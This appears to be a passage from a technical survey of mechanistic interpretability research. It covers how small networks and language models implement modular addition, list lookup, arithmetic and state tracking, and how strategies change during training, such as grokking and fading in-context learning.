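Zhong and colleagues tested their account with *circle isolation*, in which they kept only two of the main directions of variation in the network's embeddings, leaving the numbers on a single circle. Model A then answered 32.8% of inputs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, although they report 99.7% elsewhere for the same three circles and do not explain the difference. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b, and with three circles it answered every input correctly.

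Model A's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Putting these into the first factor of the Pizza formula shows how the circles compensate for each other:

| Difference between a and b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Every circle contributes almost nothing on some input pairs, but at least one other circle still gives a strong signal on those pairs. A researcher who studied only the circle with frequency 17 would find an algorithm that fails on two thirds of input pairs, even though the full network is correct on all of them.

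Each main circle also has a companion with twice its frequency. Doubling the frequency moves numbers that were opposite each other next to each other. The companion adds a logit proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w belongs to the main circle. When a and b are opposite on the main circle, cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so the companion favours the right answer exactly where the main circle is weakest. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the companions matter little in the finished network, because removing them only lowered its accuracy to 99.7%. They turn out to matter more for the size of the logits.

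### A good fit for the wrong formula

Zhong and colleagues compared the Pizza and Clock formulas with Model A's logits after isolating each main circle. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who tested only the Clock formula might have concluded that Model A roughly implements the Clock algorithm.

The wrong formula does so well because the two formulas differ only in the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Over all pairs, this factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the Clock formula explains (2/π)² ÷ (1/2), or 81%, of the variance in a perfect Pizza's logits. A Pizza formula would likewise explain 81% of the variance in a perfect Clock's logits. A score near 80% therefore shows only that the logits contain cos(w(a + b − c)), which both algorithms compute.

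Yip and colleagues found that the comparison can even favor the wrong formula. They studied a network with constant attention, which lacks the input-dependent attention that the Clock uses. Yet the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the network's complete logits, and the Pizza formula 86%. They then split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. For the absolute-value part alone, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

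The companion frequencies account for the difference. If the main circle's logit has size 1 and the companion's has size 0.42, the factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| − 0.42 cos(w(a − b)), which varies between 0.42 and 0.72 instead of between 0 and 1. Because this factor varies so little, the Clock formula explains about 99% of the total. Yip and colleagues found the doubling in other networks too, with the second-strongest frequency twice the strongest in about 84% of neurons across 151 training runs.

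This also weakens one piece of the original evidence for the Clock. Nanda and colleagues' figure of 95% is lower than the 98% from a Pizza network, so it cannot distinguish the two algorithms. Their frequency removals cannot either, since both algorithms rely on a few frequencies. Evidence of multiplication before the ReLU would favour the Clock, and Nanda and colleagues did report that two of the four attention heads approximately computed products of sines and cosines.

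### From Pizza to Clock

Fits to the logits are a poor way to classify networks, so Zhong and colleagues introduced two other measures. One of them, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. If the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two responses are identical and the measure is 1. In a Clock, each response depends on the other number, so they usually differ. Model A scored 0.99 and Model B 0.33.

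*Distance irrelevance* is the average standard deviation of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same a − b, divided by their standard deviation among all pairs. A perfect Pizza scores 0 because its correct logits depend only on a − b. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. A perfect Clock has no score, because its correct logits are all equal and the ratio is 0/0. The measure works on real Clock networks because their correct logits vary for other reasons. After isolating circles in Model B, the researchers unexpectedly found that the correct logits varied with a + b, and suggested that the last step was imperfect.

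Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks between the two designs. An *attention rate* of 0 meant constant attention, 1 meant ordinary attention, and values in between mixed the two. They also varied the width, the number of values in each token's residual stream, from 32 to 512. Among networks with circular embeddings, most were Pizzas at low attention rates and Clocks at high rates. The boundary was fairly sharp and almost a straight line, with wider networks needing a higher attention rate to become Clocks. They attribute this to extra width making the other layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. Following this trend, they trained networks of width 1,024 with ordinary attention and, after several attempts, found one that met their definition of a Pizza.

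Some networks fell between the two groups. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these could be hybrids, with some circles acting as Clocks and others as Pizzas. They did not demonstrate this, though later work sometimes cites them as having done so. An intermediate score could also come from a network in which every circle is partly Clock-like. Measuring each circle of an intermediate network in isolation would help distinguish these possibilities.

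The map also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular embeddings, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left the algorithms of these networks for future study. But the test for circularity was strict. It required each of the four main directions of variation to follow a single frequency almost perfectly, so a network that used circles but mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail. The real share of one-layer networks that use circles could therefore be higher than a third.

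### One scheme for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm. The algorithm they describe is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one replace a large modular sum with several small ones. For example, to add 50 and 51 modulo 91, one can work modulo 7 and modulo 13, since 91 = 7 × 13. Modulo 7, the numbers become 1 and 2, which add to 3. Modulo 13, they become 11 and 12, which add to 10. The only number from 0 to 90 with remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13 is 10, so the sum is 10.

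Each remainder narrows the answer down to a *coset*, a set of equally spaced numbers such as 3, 10, 17 and so on. This exact method does not work for a prime like 59, which has no smaller factors except 1. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use *approximate cosets*, which are runs of neighbours on a circle. The neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17 on the circle with frequency 17, 30 and 49 on the circle with frequency 3, and 6 and 14 on the circle with frequency 44. A neuron that responds to answers near 10 on the first circle only weakly distinguishes 10 from 3 or 17, but only 10 is at the centre of the run on all three circles. The network adds up the evidence from the circles instead of taking an exact intersection.

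This account predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues proved a bound for randomly chosen frequencies. Under this bound, five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 to give a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other by at least a tenth of its own score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. In the Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks they trained, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve across a wide range of moduli.

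They also showed that a simple formula describes the first layer of all these networks. The input to most neurons' ReLU is approximately a sine wave in a plus a sine wave in b, both with the same frequency. In many of their training settings, replacing the neurons with fitted sine waves left the accuracy at 100%. The formula for the later layers of deeper transformers also needed terms that depend on a + b. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks more often learned frequencies that produce exact cosets.

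Some of this agreement is unsurprising because the scheme is loose. Any sine wave is positive on a run of neighbours around its circle, so neurons that compute sine waves respond to approximate cosets almost by definition. The logarithmic growth and the preference for exact cosets are better evidence, because neither had to happen. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings do not show the logarithmic growth. The number of frequencies they use is about half the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or learned embeddings reduces it so much.

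It is also unclear how generally neurons settle on one frequency. He and colleagues proved that they do so under certain conditions, because the frequency with the best starting position grows fastest during training. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single neuron trained on its own can fail to settle on one frequency. This is consistent with the measurements on large networks, but it means that training on the task doesn't automatically produce the pattern.

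### Whether the Clock occurs at all

McCracken and colleagues still accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can differ in their details. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice.

They looked at the activations of all the neurons of one frequency together, before the ReLU. If attention had already added the angles, every pair of inputs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle. If it had only added the embeddings, the pairs would fill a disc, as the midpoints do in the Pizza. The pairs filled a disc in both a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation among the neurons in each network.

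They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. With either type of attention, these pairs clustered around a = b, as expected if neurons treat the two numbers alike. The statistical distance between the distributions for the two attention types was only 0.03, where 0 means identical. A design that kept the two embeddings separate was at least 0.17 from both.

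Their results for the older measures are less tidy. The distance between the two attention types was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. The scores overlapped, so neither measure can be used to classify every network correctly, but the choice of attention clearly affects how the networks respond to their inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain that ordinary attention acts as a weak non-linearity, and that some neurons in networks that use it receive the usual sine waves plus a Clock-like term that depends on a + b.

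The evidence therefore counts against a pure Clock in the first layer, but the two kinds of network still differ. Those with ordinary attention seem to do mostly what a Pizza does, plus some multiplication. That would be a mixture within a single circle, unlike the hybrids Zhong and colleagues suggested, in which different circles follow different algorithms.

### Counting the algorithms

Model A alone can be said to run one, two, three or six algorithms, depending on what counts as a difference:

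| What counts as a different algorithm | Number in Model A |
|---|---|
| A different overall scheme | 1, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem |
| A different formula for the logits | 2, main circles and companions |
| A different main frequency | 3 |
| Any separate circle | 6 |

Researchers have not settled on one way to count these algorithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites Clock and Pizza as evidence that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, and also cites the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as a framework that unifies them. These claims are compatible because Clock and Pizza can differ at a detailed level of description and still fit the same framework at a more abstract one.

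The finer levels are still needed to predict what happens when someone changes the network. The general scheme does not specify which inputs will fail if only one circle remains, but the Pizza formula correctly predicted that the failures would depend on a − b.

The level also matters for interchange interventions. Swapping only the circle with frequency 17 would usually fail, even though that circle carries a + b, because the other circles still push the output towards the base's answer. Swapping all the circles would give a high score, but it would not reveal that there are several or that each fails on different inputs.

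## Several mechanisms on one input in language models

Like the small networks trained only on modular addition, general-purpose language models run several mechanisms on the same input. The best-studied case is looking something up in a list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked questions like "What does Tim love?" To answer, a model must track which items belong together, a task researchers call *binding*.

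### Three ways to look up an item

Earlier studies supported the position hypothesis described above, in which the model retrieves an item by its position, here fourth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the *positional mechanism* and add two others. The *lexical mechanism* uses the word in the question, here "Tim", to retrieve the item paired with it. The *reflexive mechanism* follows a pointer directly to the answer word, here "tea".

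Transformers need a pointer to the answer because each token can only take in information from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can carry the information that it belongs with Tim, so the model can find "tea" when answering a later question about Tim. But "Tim" can't carry any information about "tea", which comes after it, so the lexical mechanism has nothing to match for the question "Who loves tea?" Instead, "tea" in the list carries a pointer back to "Tim", the word "tea" in the question picks up this pointer, and the last token follows it to the answer.

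All three mechanisms give the same answer to an ordinary question, so the researchers used an interchange intervention to tell them apart. The base prompt was the list above with the question about Tim. The source prompt was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" They copied the last token's activations from the source into the base at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

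| What the copied activations carry | Value in the source | Answer from the base list |
|---|---|---|
| A position | Second | jam |
| The word in the question | Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | None | tea |

"Pie" is also the correct answer to the source question, so the swap might have copied a finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers used sources in which Ann loves cod, which is not in the base list. After the swap, the model did not answer "cod". This result would be expected if the activations held a pointer to an item that the base list lacks. One layer later, the same swap did produce "cod", so the model can answer with a word missing from the list.

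Blocking attention gave further evidence for the pointer. When the answer came first in its group, the researchers stopped the question word from attending to its earlier occurrence in the list and the token after it, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked the question word from attending to any item in the list, at every layer. The lexical mechanism uses only the question word, whereas the reflexive mechanism gets its pointer from the list.

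### Position fades in the middle

The study covered nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two models did all ten. Most tasks had three items per group, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument.

In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers for groups in the middle. For those middle groups, the reflexive mechanism compensated when the answer was the first item in its group, and the lexical mechanism compensated when it was the last. Both contributed when the answer was the middle item.

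The 20% understates the influence of position, because it counts only answers from the group at exactly the indicated position. Many of the answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms came from nearby groups, so the positional signal was still present but imprecise. Probes also distinguished middle positions less accurately as the lists got longer. Lists of two or three groups have at most one middle position, which explains why position seemed sufficient in earlier studies.

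The researchers also put filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information for the first half of the list almost disappeared, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why language models often fail to use information in the middle of long texts.

### Adding the signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in one equation. The logit of the item in group i is

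Y_i = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] × [i = i_L] + w_ref[i_R] × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, which are 2, 1 and 3 in the example with jam, ale and pie. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so neighbouring groups also get some support. Its width σ is a quadratic function of i_P, so the curve can be wide in the middle of the list and narrow at the ends. Each square bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. The weights of the lexical and reflexive mechanisms depend on the group each points to, so for 20 groups the equation has 44 adjustable numbers.

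There are 8,000 ways to choose the three groups. For each, the researchers ran 150 interventions and averaged the model's output distributions. They fitted the equation on 70% of these averages and kept 15% for the final test. For the smallest Gemma model on the music task, the similarity between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.95, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical. This does not mean that the equation predicts 95% of individual answers. Giving every item the same probability scores about 0.50.

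| Version of the equation | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
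| Equal probabilities | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Removing position lowers the score most in every column, even though position selects the exact answer in only a fifth of the middle cases. Removing the lexical mechanism makes almost no difference when the answer comes first, as expected if tokens can't carry information about later ones. Predictions based on the older view, that models use position alone, score no better than equal probabilities, mostly because they treat position as exact. A blurred position alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84.

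### A sum or a choice

The combined causal models of Pîslar and colleagues assign each input to one hypothesis. Gur-Arieh and colleagues build on that method, but in their equation all three mechanisms act on every input. The 95% agreement alone cannot establish that the mechanisms act together, because they fitted the equation to averages. If the model used only one mechanism per run, but not always the same one, the average would also have three peaks.

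The two possibilities differ when mechanisms point to the same group. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that position adds 2 to the logit of group 6 and 1.5 to those of groups 5 and 7, while the lexical mechanism adds 2.5 to a single group. If the lexical mechanism points to group 14, that group gets 27% of the probability and group 7 gets 10%. If it points to group 7, that group's logit rises to 4 and it gets 65%. A model that used one mechanism per run could give group 7 at most 37%, the sum of the 27% and 10% from the first case.

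The measurements suggest that the mechanisms' effects add together. When the researchers made the positional mechanism and one of the others point to the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer. The lexical peak in the average logits also grew when it was close to the positional peak.

Some effects don't fit the equation's simple addition. The positional peak shrank when the lexical peak was close to it, and a nearby reflexive signal suppressed the lexical signal. But replacing the equation's bell curve with the measured effect of position raised the agreement to between 0.96 and 0.98, so this suppression can account for at most the small remaining gap. A weighted sum therefore describes the average output well. On this view, the positional term is large enough to decide the answer in the region that bucketing found at the ends of a ten-item list.

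### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Models also answer ordinary arithmetic prompts through many small contributions to the logits. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes that language models neither calculate with a general algorithm nor recall memorised answers. The paper studies four models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, each number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step.

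The researchers first replaced one component's activations at a time with those from another prompt and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the MLPs of the middle and late layers then form the answer (an MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately). When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer.

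Each of the thousands of neurons in an MLP adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly. Single neurons also seem to be a workable unit of analysis for other tasks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 neurons almost fully accounted for how a Llama model chooses between singular and plural verbs.

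Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to the size of one number, a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such heuristic. It counted any overlap above 60% as a match, so the labels are approximate.

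A few heuristics of this type can together determine an answer. For 226 − 68, a range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. Requiring an even result leaves 16, and requiring a remainder of 3 after division by 5 leaves 158, 168 and 178. A second range, from 150 to 159, leaves only 158.

To test whether the model relies on the heuristics, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that matched the heuristic, and by less on other prompts. The model still answered many of the matching prompts correctly, partly because other heuristics also supported the right answer. The researchers then switched off neurons for the heuristics that each prompt matched. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

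In a comparison of 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones matched more heuristic neurons on average, but the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was smaller. This total therefore predicts errors better than the number of matching heuristics, though the difference in contribution was small.

### Digits, stages and formats

An even number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must end in 8, so neurons that seem to follow unrelated heuristics might be computing the last digit together. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested whether models calculate one digit at a time. They scored each neuron by how well its activity distinguishes the possible sums in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units, and formed a group for each column.

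They then swapped one group between two prompts. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, swapping the units group should change the answer to 573. The results for addition in Llama 3 8B were:

| Group swapped | Original answer loses | Intended answer gains | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 79 points | 31 points | 51% |
| Tens | 57 points | 23 points | 33% |
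| Hundreds | 77 points | 46 points | 68.5% |

In each case the intended answer gained far more probability than any other combination of the two answers' digits. This is good evidence that the model handles the columns partly separately. But the separation is incomplete. When the researchers swapped the units group, the original answer lost 79 points, while all the other combinations of digits together gained only 49. The other 30 points went to numbers that don't combine the two answers' digits. The groups are also large: on average, 60% of the neurons in a layer belong to one of them. In Llama 3 70B, only 15% to 34% of the answers changed as intended.

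Baeumel and colleagues left sums that carry from one column to the next out of their main experiments. In a separate test, they took the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries into the tens, and swapped it into 347 + 231 = 578. This raised the probability of 572, which changes only the units digit, much more than that of 582, which also includes the carry. The carry must therefore reach the tens by another route, which they did not identify. Their results support the view that the model adds each column separately, but don't establish that it follows the complete method taught in schools.

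The researchers also looked at the highest-scoring neurons in each group and found heuristics like those from the 2024 study. A neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They suggest that such heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits, but call this part of their analysis preliminary.

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used probes on a related Llama 3 model with 32 layers. The probes could decode the form of the sum by about layer 14, and both the carries and the total almost perfectly by layer 19. They could decode the individual digits clearly only in the last few layers. The correct answer first became the model's top prediction somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

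If the total really appears before its digits, the model can't be assembling it digit by digit. But the probes for the total only had to distinguish ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, so they could succeed by reading the last digit alone. Yan's study also had no interventions, so it does not show whether the model uses the carries to work out the total.

Another way to test the heuristics is to ask the same question in different forms. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. They searched for the important neurons in each format separately, then kept those that appeared in all three. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer were enough to preserve nearly all performance, with attention and the earlier layers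 left intact.

When a model solved a problem in words or code but failed on it in symbols, Naganna and colleagues also copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states. The result is weaker evidence about how the model calculates, because these neurons are in the layers that write the answer, and copying their activations may only copy the answer. It does show that the answer has a compatible form in all three formats.

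The heuristic labels were less stable. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, and the average across the four operations was 31%. Exact agreement is a strict test because a neuron can have several labels, and the sets did overlap considerably. But a label that changes with the question's wording may not accurately describe what the neuron does.

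### Telling a heap of rules from an algorithm

Removing neurons cannot show whether a model uses a collection of separate rules or an algorithm spread over many neurons, because in both cases accuracy should fall on the inputs where the removed neurons are active. Neither can examining neurons one at a time. In the Clock and Pizza networks, each neuron alone looks like a crude periodic rule, but a short formula describes what they all do together.

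The two explanations differ in whether a group of neurons jointly computes an intermediate variable. In a distributed algorithm, it does, and later layers use that variable. In a heap of rules, each neuron supports certain answers independently, and the only way to describe the whole is to list the rules.

An experiment could test this by swapping the activations of an entire group of neurons that supposedly computes the last digit of a sum. If the group does compute that digit, its activations for 13 + 5 and 26 + 42 should be interchangeable, because both sums end in 8, and activations from 13 + 6 should change only the last digit of the answer. If many of the neurons instead follow rules about the separate numbers, such as "the first number is odd", even the swap between 13 + 5 and 26 + 42 should often cause errors. The researcher would need to test pairs of numbers that were not used to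 choose the group.

A second step would be to replace the group's activations with values from a short formula, as McCracken and colleagues did successfully with sine waves in modular addition networks. If the group implemented a collection of separate rules, no short formula would work.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, come closest to this experiment in a general language model. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months.

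Using distributed alignment search, the researchers found that the addition happens mainly in the MLP of layer 18. Just before this MLP, they could swap the starting month or the number of months separately, with an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, while the IIA for the resulting month reached 100%. When they copied the result from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the plain sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month. For questions the model had answered with the wrong month, such as twenty months after October, copying the result still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. Many of the errors therefore arise when the model converts the sum to a month.

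Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, account for most of its contribution to addition. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas removing all the other neurons in the same MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to a circle with the same period. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, so this explanation overlaps with the one based on digits. Within a group, individual neurons point in different directions on the circle, and their sum points to the correct remainder. Removing just the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability to neighbouring numbers of the opposite parity.

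These results favour a distributed algorithm for addition in this layer. The neurons jointly produce a sum that later layers use for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues also changed the answer by setting the circles to a different sum, but they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, so the circles may not carry all the information. They did not explain how the model converts the sum to a month. They studied only one model, and others may add differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when each answer is a single token, networks can learn several strategies for addition, and the resulting representation depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training.

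### A shortcut that narrows the answer

Two mechanisms can also each supply part of an answer. In the reshuffling task of Li, Guo and Andreas, some models used only the associative algorithm, with its repeated doubling. Others first computed parity (whether the number of swaps is even or odd). Parity is easy to compute because the order of the reshufflings doesn't matter. The model only has to compute whether the number of odd reshufflings is odd. Only the models that computed parity had early attention heads that attended to the odd reshufflings.

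Parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving three of six for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. The slower computation then selects one of the remaining orders. For three objects, the researchers saw this division in the activations near the end of the network. The six orders formed the corners of a triangular prism, with parity along its length and the rest of the information in the triangle. If the output step added one point for the right parity and one for the right corner of the triangle, the correct order would get 2 and every other order at most 1. The last step could therefore be a sum, as in the lookup task, although here neither part is enough to determine the answer alone.

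Besides the parity probe, Li, Guo and Andreas used an intervention to find out which models took the shortcut. They took two sequences that differed only in the first reshuffling and ran the model on the altered one. At a chosen layer, they restored the original activations for every token up to a certain position, then checked whether the original answer came back. The two algorithms predict different results:

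| Test | Associative algorithm | With the parity shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the start, parity unchanged | Deeper layers need exponentially longer restored sections | Same |
| Restoring the start, parity changed | Same as when parity is unchanged | After the early layers, only restoring the whole sequence works fully |
| Sequences much longer than in training | Order and parity fail at the same length | Parity stays correct for longer than order |

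The second row follows from how early the model computes parity. Once the last token holds the wrong parity, restoring the tokens before it can't correct the answer. Across a large area, the intervention works completely for some pairs and fails completely for others, and sorting the pairs by parity separates these two groups. Averaging over all pairs gives 50% in this area, which makes the intervention seem to restore the answer halfway.

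The trained models matched these patterns, and the wrong answers in the half-restored area had the wrong parity, as predicted. For every model, the probes and the interventions indicated the same type. Models that used only the associative algorithm generally did better on longer sequences than those that used the shortcut. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two types. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the shortcut if they had not. Training a model first to predict parity made it adopt the shortcut.

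None of these models updated the order step by step as they read the reshufflings. General language models don't seem to update step by step either. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) told four models that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, then that someone swaps the contents of R and S. The models kept the original pairings and applied the swap only when a question required it, rather than updating their record of both boxes immediately.

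In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly. The same number of random heads answered 34%, about chance for three objects. One group of the 38 heads selects a position in the list. Replacing only their attention pattern with one from a prompt that required a different position raised the logit of the object at that position by 6.8. In a control where the objects changed but the position did not, the logit of the new object rose by only 0.3.

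*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that models gather the relevant context when they have to answer instead of continuously updating a record of the world. The result of testing a hypothesis can therefore depend on where in the text the researcher tests it. If a researcher looked for the variable "what Box R contains now" just after the sentence about the swap, interventions there would mostly fail, even though the model uses the new pairing when it answers.

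## Networks that change strategy during training

A network may use one mechanism early in training and another later, so the result of a test can depend on when the researcher runs it, as well as on where in the text.

### Grokking

A network learning modular addition changes strategy while its training and test accuracy stay flat. Nanda and colleagues, whose network learned the Clock algorithm, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but kept failing on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

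To find out what happened before the jump, Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's algorithm and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints, using two measures of error. The *restricted loss* is the network's error when only the algorithm's five frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the algorithm forms. The *excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Removing them has little effect on a network that has memorised its training pairs, so the excluded loss rises only as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

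| Passes through the data | Training error | Test error | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

In the middle period, the network gradually moves from memorised answers to the algorithm, while its training and test errors stay the same. Test accuracy jumps later, as the network loses its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to *weight decay*, which constantly shrinks the network's weights during training and so favours whichever solution needs smaller ones. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks did not grok.

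*Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Varma and colleagues with a more general version of this explanation, in which a circuit that memorises competes with a more efficient one that generalises. They used it to predict correctly that a network can also lose test accuracy it has gained, or make a delayed jump in test accuracy that stops partway.

Both measures require knowing the final algorithm, so nobody could have used them to forecast the jump. They also measure only frequencies, so they don't show whether a Clock or a Pizza is forming.

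### Two ways to label a character

A network can also replace a general strategy with one that relies on memory. In *in-context learning*, a network uses examples in its input to do a task, without any change to its weights. This ability sometimes appears during training and later fades. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs.

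Each input contained two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third character, the query, for the network to label. There were 12,800 classes of character, with 20 drawings and one fixed label per class. One of the two examples always came from the same class as the query. The network could therefore succeed in two ways:

- The *context strategy* finds the example that resembles the query and copies its label.
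- The *hybrid strategy* uses the label that the network remembers for the query's class, but only if that label appears somewhere in the input. Singh and colleagues call it "context-constrained in-weights learning".

The context strategy and the hybrid strategy are both always right on the training data, so the researchers built four test sets to tell them apart. In the *flipped* set, the two examples have each other's labels. If X normally has label 24 and Y has label 25, the input shows X with 25 and Y with 24, followed by X as the query. The context strategy gives 25, which counts as correct here, and the hybrid strategy gives 24.

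| Test set | Context strategy | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The examples have the labels 0 and 1 instead of their own | 100% | 50% |
| The right label appears, but next to an unrelated character | 50% | 100% |
| Neither the query's class nor its label appears | Fails | Fails |
| The two examples have each other's labels | 100% | 0% |

These are the scores a perfect network would get if it used only one strategy. In every row but the third, the researchers considered only the two labels in the input, so guessing gives 50%. The third row tests whether the network can answer purely from memory, which it barely learned to do. Even after very long training, it was right 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% for guessing.

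The context strategy formed first and soon determined the network's answers. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network could use both the context strategy and the hybrid strategy, and its score on flipped labels fell steadily. By the end that score was 0%, so the hybrid strategy determined every answer. Different random starting weights changed the timing but not the overall pattern.

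Other changes to the setup had larger effects. With 1,600 classes and 5 drawings of each, the context strategy never emerged. In networks with MLPs, when there were 12,800 classes and 5 drawings of each, it faded and then came back, so even a long decline may not be final.

### Swapping parts between checkpoints

The switch took place within the same network. While the context strategy was dominant, heads in the first layer attended from each label to the character before it and copied information about that character to the label's position. Heads in the second layer then attended to the label whose copied information matched the query and copied that label to the output.

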